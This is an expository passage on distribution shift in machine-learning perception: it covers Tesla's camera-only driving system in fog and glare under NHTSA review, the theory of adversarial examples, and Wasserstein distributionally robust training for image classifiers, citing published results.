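Average performance would not reveal the problem. If errors were 1,000 times as frequent as usual on one mile in 100,000, the overall error rate would rise by only 1%. But for the driver in the fog, Q consists only of foggy miles, and the error rate on those miles is what matters.

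More driving helps here, unlike with the ageing gas sensors, because fog occurs in P and new examples keep arriving. But it helps slowly, since doubling the fleet's mileage in the example would raise the count only from three to six. Repeating the same three examples more often during training would give them more weight but add no new kinds of fog.

A company can instead search its recordings for the rare scenes. But if the search relies on software that recognises poor visibility, it will tend to miss the same scenes the software misses on the road. Labels assigned after crashes would help, although Tesla's admission about its own data suggests it could not always find even those. Simulated fog is another possible source, but in the street-scene comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, scores on simulated fog predicted scores on real fog poorly.

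### Noticing that the camera cannot see

Detecting degradation is a practical form of out-of-distribution detection, but here an alert is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 29 metres each second. The driver in the fog example needs 104 metres, so an alert 50 metres before a stopped vehicle comes too late.

Missing detail in an image can be hard to recognise. Glare may cover only the small part of the image that contains the car ahead and leave the lane markings sharp. An empty road in fog can look the same as a road with a car hidden in the fog, so a model may be confident that the way is clear. Electrek reports that condensation can also form between the camera lens and its cover, and that the software sometimes fails to detect it.

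A more sensitive detector would miss fewer of these cases but raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor on 10 miles in every million and the detector catches 95% of them. If it also raises a false alarm on one clear mile in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms and 9.5 correct ones per million miles. Drivers may learn to ignore it, and if the car also brakes at each alarm, the false alarms are themselves dangerous.

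The agency has asked for the figures needed to judge this trade-off: the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases for both versions of the detector, and the thresholds Tesla used. It has also asked which changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the detector to miss more real cases.

Even when the system correctly detects that visibility is degraded, the driver may not notice the alert. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes such a statement has less reason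 to watch the road in fog, so a clear alert is more important.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. 试驾备忘录 describes a related argument that conflicts between sensors create ambiguity, which is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor.

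Musk conceded to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla on this subject, replies that high-resolution radars have been available for years. It also reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk against removing radar.

Tesla gave the agency a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in the nine crashes, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title because the document is not public.

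Tesla's proposed remedy for glare is to change how the software uses the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, cites an April 2025 earnings call on which Tesla announced "direct photon-counting". The company said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

The name suggests that the model receives the sensor's raw readings rather than a picture processed for human viewers. If so, the feature could preserve differences that the processing discards, such as the one-level difference in brightness in the fog example. It could not recover detail from pixels that had reached their limit, so the claim that it eliminates the effect of glare is hard to accept without test results. The agency has asked for those results, and also wants to know which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in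 each crash.

### What a second kind of sensor adds

Radar sends out radio waves and times their reflections. Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Sun glare does not affect radar. Radar also measures relative speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave.

Ordinary car radar locates objects only coarsely by direction, so a stopped car in the lane can be hard to distinguish from a metal sign above it. Lidar supplies its own light with laser pulses and gives a much more detailed shape. But its wavelengths are close to those of visible light, so fog and dust scatter the pulses too.

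Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of stopped cars and a radar misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 2% of stopped cars. Suppose also that in 100,000 miles the camera reports one nonexistent obstacle and the radar reports ten.

| Rule for braking | Missed cars in fog | False braking per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 20% | 1 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 2% | about 11 |
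| Both sensors report an obstacle | 28% | almost none |
| Camera always, radar only in fog (1% of miles) | 2% | about 1.1 |

Musk objects to systems like the one that brakes for either sensor, and his objection has merit in that case. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking would make fog more dangerous than with the camera alone. Using radar only in fog largely avoids both problems, but the car has to recognise the fog, so it still needs degradation detection. Radar can make that detection easier, since a radar echo where the camera detects nothing is a sign that the camera may be failing.

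In principle, a second sensor cannot raise the lowest achievable error m_Q, because the best rule can ignore it. It lowers m_Q whenever it supplies useful information that the camera has lost. Musk's argument can therefore be right about a particular radar and the software Tesla had in 2021, but not about radar in general. Training a model to combine the sensors well requires recordings from both in fog, glare and dust, which are as rare as camera images taken in those conditions.

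The hardware's price is now a weaker objection, at least in China. 试驾备忘录 reports that a lidar costs thousands of yuan (hundreds of dollars) and that cars selling for around 100,000 yuan now include one. Adding a sensor to 3.2 million existing cars would cost far more per car than installing it in the factory, because each would need new parts, wiring and calibration. Tesla would also have to collect new training data, because most of the cars it has built without radar cannot have recorded radar signals to match their images.

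## Writing an attack as a nearby distribution

Fog and glare degrade a camera's pictures in the same way whatever software processes them. An adversary can study the software and look for the change that causes the most errors, and that change may be too small for a person to see. Changes chosen this way also shift the data from P to another distribution Q, but whether Q is close to P depends on how we measure the distance between distributions.

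### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and always found one that was hard to see. For AlexNet, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture file. Random noise of a similar size does very little. One small network misclassified every handwritten digit in its training set after tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, but classified them all correctly after random noise averaging 0.1.

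Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each pixel and colour. Let every weight be either +0.02 or −0.02. Let the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the adversary may make to any input, be 8/255, or eight brightness levels. To lower the score, the adversary reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but all of them work in the same direction:

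3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 = 1.93

If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 = 0.035

The score of a dog picture therefore falls from 1 to −0.93 under attack but stays close to 1 under random noise. With n inputs, the attack moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same size. This factor is 55 here and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, a common input size for ImageNet models.

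Goodfellow's team confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation does not apply to them exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks' outputs along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line passed through many regions, each of which has its own linear model, and it usually crossed more of them than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. Small effects can still add up when the slope varies, if most of them change the output in the same direction, but the linear model is not proof that this happens in a deep network.

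A deep network's loss measures how wrong its answer is. To attack the network, one uses the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each input increased slightly. The procedure that computes gradients for training can also compute this one. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method changes every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls back any input that has moved more than ε.

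Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is too slow for large networks, so researchers estimate it with strong attacks. An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so the estimate can be too high but not too low. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

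### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. A transport plan pairs inputs from P with inputs from Q, and W₁(P, Q) is the average distance between paired inputs under the best plan. W∞(P, Q) uses the longest distance instead of the average, so it is at most ε if some plan moves no input further than ε. Here, the distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any pixel.

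Suppose P consists of ordinary digital photographs, and Q consists of the same photographs with a tenth of a brightness level added to every pixel. Photographs in P have only whole brightness levels, so P and Q have no picture in common and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Replacing every photograph with random static would give the same value. But each pixel changes by just 0.1/255, so both Wasserstein distances are about 0.0004.

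A shift can also be small in total variation distance but large in W∞. If a faulty camera returns a black frame for one picture in a hundred, and every ordinary picture contains at least one white pixel, the total variation distance is 0.01 but W∞ is 1, the whole range of brightness.

So an attack that moves every pixel by a hair leaves the data almost unchanged by one measure and entirely different by the other. Total variation is the relevant measure for methods that reweight training examples, which fail where P has no data. The Wasserstein distance suits questions about small movements, because it takes into account how far apart two inputs are. (Neither distance settles whether the altered pictures leave the data manifold, the thin set of inputs that the data-generating process can actually produce.)

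A model's output can change substantially even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If a score changes by at most L for each unit the input moves, its average under Q differs from its average under P by at most L · W₁(P, Q). For the linear model above, L is 3,072 × 0.02, or about 61, so the average score can change by 1.93 under a distribution only 0.031 away.

### The worst distribution within reach

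The adversary may change the inputs but not the correct answers, so let the distance between two examples be infinite if their answers differ. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, note that an attacker who can change each input by up to ε then corresponds to a distribution shift of up to ε in W∞. For any fixed model f,

max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)] = E_P[max over x′ within ε of x of loss(f(x′), y)]

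where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. The left side is the worst expected loss over all nearby distributions. The right side attacks every example separately and averages the results. They are equal because neither can exceed the other:

1. Take any Q within ε of P. Some transport plan pairs each example (x, y) from P with an example (x′, y) from Q that has the same answer and lies within ε of x.
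2. The loss at x′ cannot exceed the worst loss within ε of x. Averaging over all the pairs, the expected loss under Q cannot exceed the right side.
3. Now replace each x from P with the point x* within ε of it where the loss is highest. The new examples (x*, y) follow a distribution Q*.
4. Pairing each x with its x* moves nothing further than ε, so Q* is one of the distributions on the left. Its expected loss equals the right side, so the left side is at least as large.

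If no point reaches the highest loss exactly, points that come arbitrarily close to it serve equally well.

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the right side is the share of examples that the model already gets wrong or that an attack within the budget can make it get wrong. This share is 100% minus the robust accuracy, so measuring robust accuracy is the same as measuring accuracy under the worst distribution within ε of P.

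In the two-class sensor example, an adversary causes more errors than a fault of the same size. The fixed offset of 0.5 gave an error of 8.0% because it pushed only class A towards the threshold. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can push both classes towards it, by raising class A readings and lowering class B readings. A reading then crosses the threshold if it was already more than one standard deviation from its class average in that direction, so the error is 15.9% for both classes.

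After the attack, the class averages are −0.5 and +0.5. The best threshold is still 0, so no rule can do better on these readings, and the whole increase of 13.6 points comes from lost information. In adversarial pictures, by contrast, people can still recognise the dog, so the information is still there and a better model could in principle avoid the error.

Unlimited data from P do not protect against such an adversary. Mehrabi and colleagues studied the large-sample limit and found that lowering the worst-case loss can require accepting a higher ordinary loss. For a linear prediction θ · x with squared error, and a budget ε in the distance W₂ (which uses the root-mean-square movement), they derive

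worst-case loss = (√E_P[(y − θ · x)²] + ε‖θ‖)²

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose a single input x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary training approaches a slope of 1, which has a loss of 0.25 under P and, with ε = 0.5, a worst-case loss of 1.00. A slope of 0.71 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.87 but raises the ordinary loss to 0.33. More data from P would only determine the slope of 1 more precisely.

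The conflict does not arise in every problem. Mehrabi's team found that for two bell-curve classes and straight-line distance, the same linear classifier is best with or without an adversary. The sensor is an example, since its best threshold is 0 in both cases.

### Training against an average budget

Robust training minimizes a model's worst-case loss. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) limit the average change across examples instead of the change to each one. They measure the change to an input by c, the squared distance between its old and new positions, and the adversary may choose any distribution Q that keeps the average of c at or below ρ.

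This adversary is stronger because it can leave some examples unchanged and use the saved budget on others. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that, to cause as many errors as possible, the adversary should use its budget on the examples closest to being misclassified. The table applies this to the sensor.

| Limit on the change in the readings | Worst error with the threshold at 0 |
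|---|---|
| The same offset of 0.5 for every reading | 8.0% |
| At most 0.5 for each reading (W∞) | 15.9% |
| Root-mean-square change of 0.5 (W₂) | 52% |
| Average change of 0.5 (W₁) | 68% |

With a limit on the average change, the adversary moves only readings within 1.23 of the threshold. With a limit on each reading, it needs an average change of only 0.04, because most readings are either out of reach or already on the wrong side of the threshold.

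Searching over all distributions directly is impractical, so Sinha's team used a dual formula that turns the problem into a search around each example:

max over Q with average cost ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss] = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_P[φ_γ]}

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of {loss(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x′, x)}

One can think of γ as a penalty on the adversary per unit of movement. At each example, φ_γ is the highest value of the loss minus the penalty that the adversary can achieve. For any allowed Q and any γ, the loss at a moved example equals the loss minus the penalty, which is at most φ_γ, plus the penalty, which averages at most γρ. The right side is therefore an upper limit. The harder half of the theorem shows that the two sides are equal at the γ that minimizes the right side.

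Instead of choosing a budget ρ, the team fixed the price γ and repeated three steps:

1. Draw an example from the training data.
2. Starting from its input, take several gradient steps (15 in the experiments) that raise the loss minus the payment.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss at the altered input, keeping the original answer.

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same loop but limits each change to ε instead of penalizing it. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) says that penalizing movement is still common in practice, and tests new versions of this approach on small photographs and control tasks.

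The distance penalty makes the search in step 2 reliable only if the loss is smooth and the penalty's weight, γ, is large. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most L for each unit the input moves. Subtracting γ times the squared distance adds a downward curvature of 2γ, so if γ is greater than L/2, the penalized loss has a single peak and gradient steps lead to it. With a smaller γ there may be several peaks, and the search can stop at the wrong one. A large γ also keeps the adversary from moving inputs far, so the guarantee covers only small perturbation budgets.

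Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The slope of such a network jumps where a unit switches on, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is then NP-hard, and they use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit.

With high probability, the following guarantee holds for every budget ρ:

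worst expected loss within ρ of P ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the n training examples + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

The guarantee covers inputs that were not in the training set, and it is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the changes found in training. But its last term also grows with the model's complexity, and the team concedes that for deep networks it can be too large to be useful. The team left this term out when plotting the guarantee for its own networks. Applying the dual formula directly to a test set also avoids the term, but then the result covers only changes to those examples.

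Their method and the others tested all kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits. The condition for a single peak held for 98% of the training digits. Under small attacks, their method matched or outperformed training with the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. When the team lowered the penalty on changes to allow larger ones, the condition failed for more than 10% of the digits, and their method did worse than the others against large attacks. Training with their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

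In another experiment, the team tested whether robust training helps a simulated controller handle physical changes. The controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, an adversary slightly altered the state of the cart and pole after each movement. Both this robust controller and an ordinary one lasted all 400 steps under the original conditions. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps and the robust one 334. With a pole half as long, they lasted 245 and 400 steps, and under five times the gravity they lasted 190 and 399. The team did not include a controller trained on randomly varied poles, so the experiment does not show whether training with an adversary works better than training with random variation.

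### Results from 2025

Robust training can overfit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a Wasserstein method, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 53.2% and fell to 46.6% by the end of training. With ordinary adversarial training, it fell from 52.9% to 45.2%.

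The team attributes much of this decline to the limited number of training pictures, so more data from P could reduce it. To allow for the difference between the sample and P, their remedy also lets the adversary change how much each training picture counts, within a second budget. This puts more weight on the pictures where the attack does the most damage. With this remedy, the decline shrank to 3.4 points (from 52.0% to 48.6%). Stopping the older method at its peak would have been slightly better, but the team found that peak by checking the test results, which a developer should not do.

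Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested five published networks that already resisted attacks in which the change to each picture was limited. All five did much worse when the same budget of 8/255 instead limited the root-mean-square change across all pictures. The team then trained the networks against the second kind of attack for up to 20 more passes, using only the original CIFAR-10 pictures.

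| Extra data in the original training | Unaltered pictures | Limit on each picture (W∞) | Root-mean-square limit (W₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2019 network) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| None (2024 network) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Outside photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic pictures | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
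| 20 million synthetic pictures | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

The extra training improved accuracy under the root-mean-square attack in every case. But it lowered accuracy under the other attack for the three networks that had learned from additional data, perhaps because the extra training used only the smaller, original dataset.

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found that the attack Bai's team used wastes much of its budget. That attack reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7%. Le's team used the same method of finding harmful changes but divided the budget among the pictures more efficiently, and accuracy fell to 31.4%. A better search for nearby errors reduced it to 25.2%. It is unclear how much of the improvement from Bai's extra training would remain under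 the stronger attack.

Le and colleagues also compared the three kinds of budget on three datasets, with one network per dataset. Each figure is the network's lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered | Limit on each picture (W∞) | Root-mean-square limit (W₂) | Average limit (W₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
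| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Robust accuracy therefore means little unless we know which kind of budget limited the attack. The two average limits also allow large changes to individual pictures, so under those limits it is less safe to assume that the correct answer stays the same.

Le's team also proved that ranking models by worst-case cross-entropy can reverse their ranking by robust accuracy, and found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which it did. Robust training normally minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a model with ten classes gives 11% to the correct one and about 9.9% to each of the others. Its answer is right, but its loss is 2.2. A model that gives 49% to the correct class and 51% to a wrong one answers incorrectly, yet its loss is only 0.7.

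This weakens guarantees like the one from Sinha's team, but they still limit the error rate. Any wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a guaranteed worst-case loss of 0.14 implies an error rate of at most about 20%.

### An opponent who responds to retraining

Unlike the weather, an attacker's choices change when a developer retrains a model. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a question of who goes first. If the attacker must commit to a procedure that ignores the model, that procedure defines a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure uses the model's parameters, the distribution changes with the model. Several proposed detectors learned to recognise existing adversarial examples but failed once attackers took the detectors into account.

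Refitting the sensor to one particular Q can make it more vulnerable. After the fixed offset of 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.5 brought the error back down to 2.3%. But suppose an adversary with a budget of 0.5 produced that offset and now responds to the new threshold by lowering the class B readings instead. Half of them are below 1.0 before the attack, so the adversary can push that half below 0.5. It can push only 2.3% of the class A readings above 0.5. The average error is then 26.1%, compared with 15.9% if the threshold had stayed at 0.

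The W∞ identity still holds despite this objection because it concerns one fixed model, and each model has its own worst Q. But we can no longer find the recoverable loss by refitting the model to Q and measuring the improvement, because refitting the model changes its worst Q. The relevant minimum is the lowest worst-case error any model can achieve, which is 15.9% for the sensor.

Adversarial training generates new examples against the current version of the model throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error on fast-gradient examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%.

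Some attacks depend on the model more closely than others. When Goodfellow's team gave the original network the examples designed for the adversarially trained one, they still caused an error of 40.9%. Szegedy and colleagues found that many examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, barely visible patterns that each fool a network on most photographs and also work well on other networks. Adding one such pattern to every picture is a fixed offset, much like a sensor fault, and a developer could collect examples of it and retrain.

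Attacks are not the only shifts that depend on the model. The robot arms also produced their own unfamiliar inputs, because each wrong movement changed the next image. But an attacker searches for the inputs with the highest loss, while a robot reaches difficult ones by accident.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues also question the assumption that attackers can make only small changes. They looked for a real system whose attackers must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers will accept obvious cropping. Spammers can write a message from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite any code that does not affect what the program does.

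Researchers often motivate work on adversarial perturbations with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" points out that it would be easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also knocks signs over. A detector that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs is not obviously an improvement.

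The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes pixels at the edge of a white object on a black background by the full range of brightness, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. Changes within a larger budget can be easy or hard to see, depending on where they are.

These are strong objections to using robust accuracy as a measure of security. An attacker who can alter individual pixels and does not need to hide the changes has more options than one who must hide them, including all of the same ones. Low robust accuracy is therefore a bad sign, but a system with high robust accuracy may still be insecure.

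The same limit applies to physical changes. Robust accuracy at 8/255 covers every shift that moves each pixel by at most eight brightness levels, whether it comes from an attacker or a slightly miscalibrated sensor. But dimming a picture by 10% lowers a white pixel by about 25 levels, and fog or a different exposure can change pixels far more. This may be partly why Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness on new photographs. Sinha's adversary may have been more useful for the cart and pole because it altered their position and movement, which a heavier pole or stronger gravity also affects.

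## How errors in random noise predict adversarial errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial errors and noise errors come from the same set of errors. If a model misclassifies even 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, we should expect to find an error very close to the picture itself. Mostly separate groups of researchers have studied the two kinds of error. They can look like separate faults because a network that fails on a barely altered picture usually gives the right answer when every pixel changes at random by a much larger amount.

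### Two measurements of one error set

A model's error set, E, consists of all the inputs on which it answers wrongly. Ford and colleagues start from a correctly classified picture x₀ and assume that the alterations they consider leave the correct answer unchanged. They then measure two things:

- μ is the share of noisy copies of x₀ that fall in E. Each copy adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
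- d is the distance from x₀ to the nearest point in E, so an adversary whose budget exceeds d can make the model fail.

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing one value by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, while changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives a distance of 5.54.

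The two measurements need not agree, because a tiny region of errors right next to the picture would make d small but leave μ near zero.

### The nearest error behind a flat boundary

In a linear model, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and μ and d determine each other. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has, and a copy crosses when it exceeds d. This gives

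μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point with a share μ of the curve below it. This point is negative when μ is less than one half, which is why there is a minus sign. The two-class sensor is the one-dimensional case. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold 1.0 from the class average, its error rate was 2.3%.

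For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of σ√n for n pixel values. That is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, where the nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

With so many dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies (5.54, give or take 0.07), so the copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around x₀. The boundary cuts off a cap containing 1% of that surface. On an ordinary globe, such a cut would be 98% of the way from the centre to the edge, but in 3,072 dimensions it is only 4% of the way out. This is because the squared length of the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so very little of it points in any one of them, and nearly all of the surface lies close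 to the equator whichever direction we call north.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that the factor of √n between random noise and attacks on a linear model also applies when the boundary curves only slightly. They also found that the factor is √(n/m) for an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen independent directions. An attacker who can search 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only 10 times the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

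### What the geometry proves for every model

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for an error set of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies falls in E, then

share of copies within distance r of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

with equality when the boundary is flat. The theorem is a relative of the rule that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. Here, a flat boundary leaves the fewest points close to the errors.

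The right side reaches one half when r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. A model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 must therefore have an error within 0.23 of at least half of the noisy copies. This limit holds for every architecture and training method, so a model's errors can be further than this from the typical noisy copy only if it makes fewer errors in noise.

The theorem does not apply to the clean picture, which is at the centre of the sphere, far from the noisy copies. Suppose a model answered correctly everywhere within 5.71 of x₀ and wrongly everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would lie outside that ball, and the median copy would be about 0.17 from an error, consistent with the theorem. But the clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest error. Whether real networks have errors close to clean pictures depends on the shape of their boundaries and can only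 be determined by experiment.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one trained on noisy pictures and one trained on adversarial examples. For ImageNet, they tested an ordinary and a noise-trained version of Inception v3. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error.

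For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction of 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network departed most from this prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted. The paper plots the agreement but gives no overall figure for it. The true distances may be shorter than those the attack found. When the team repeated the search from noisy copies instead of clean pictures, all five networks came close to the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality.

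For an individual picture, the distance to an adversarial error can differ considerably from the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.04, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081, but the attack found an error at 0.159. The predicted distance doesn't match the stated error rate of 0.21%, which gives 0.115, whereas 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%. The attack's error was further away than either prediction.

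For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the picture. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. A second attack, free to aim for any wrong class, found an error at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so either the network often gave them other wrong labels or the boundary near the picture is curved.

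The best evidence that the two kinds of error are related comes from another CIFAR-10 picture. At σ = 0.05 the error rate was about 1.7%, for which the formula predicts a distance of 0.11, and the attack found an error at 0.12. The noisy copies were typically 2.8 from the clean picture. When the team averaged many of the misclassified copies, most of the random variation cancelled out. The average was only 0.33 from the clean picture, and the network misclassified it too. The noise errors evidently shared a direction, and an attacker could reach an error by moving a much shorter distance that way. The pattern is not universal, since some adversarial errors belonged to a different wrong class from the noise errors around the same picture.

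### Which corruptions got better and which got worse

If the two kinds of error are related, training against one should reduce the other. In the team's tests, adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and noise training gave some protection against attacks. The team also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities. The noise-trained network in the table was trained on images with noise of σ up to 0.1.

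| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
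| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy by about 5 points, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on seven of the 15 corruptions and noise training lowered it on eight. Accuracy fell most on fog and contrast. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training. A network trained on stronger noise, with σ up to 0.4, averaged 74.7%, which was lower than the ordinary network's average.

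A likely reason is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore small differences between pixels, because noise makes them unreliable. In a foggy or low-contrast picture, only those small differences show the object. Fog and low contrast also change a picture by far more than a small perturbation budget allows. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves the picture by 6.9, about 30 times the distance of 0.23 in the earlier example.

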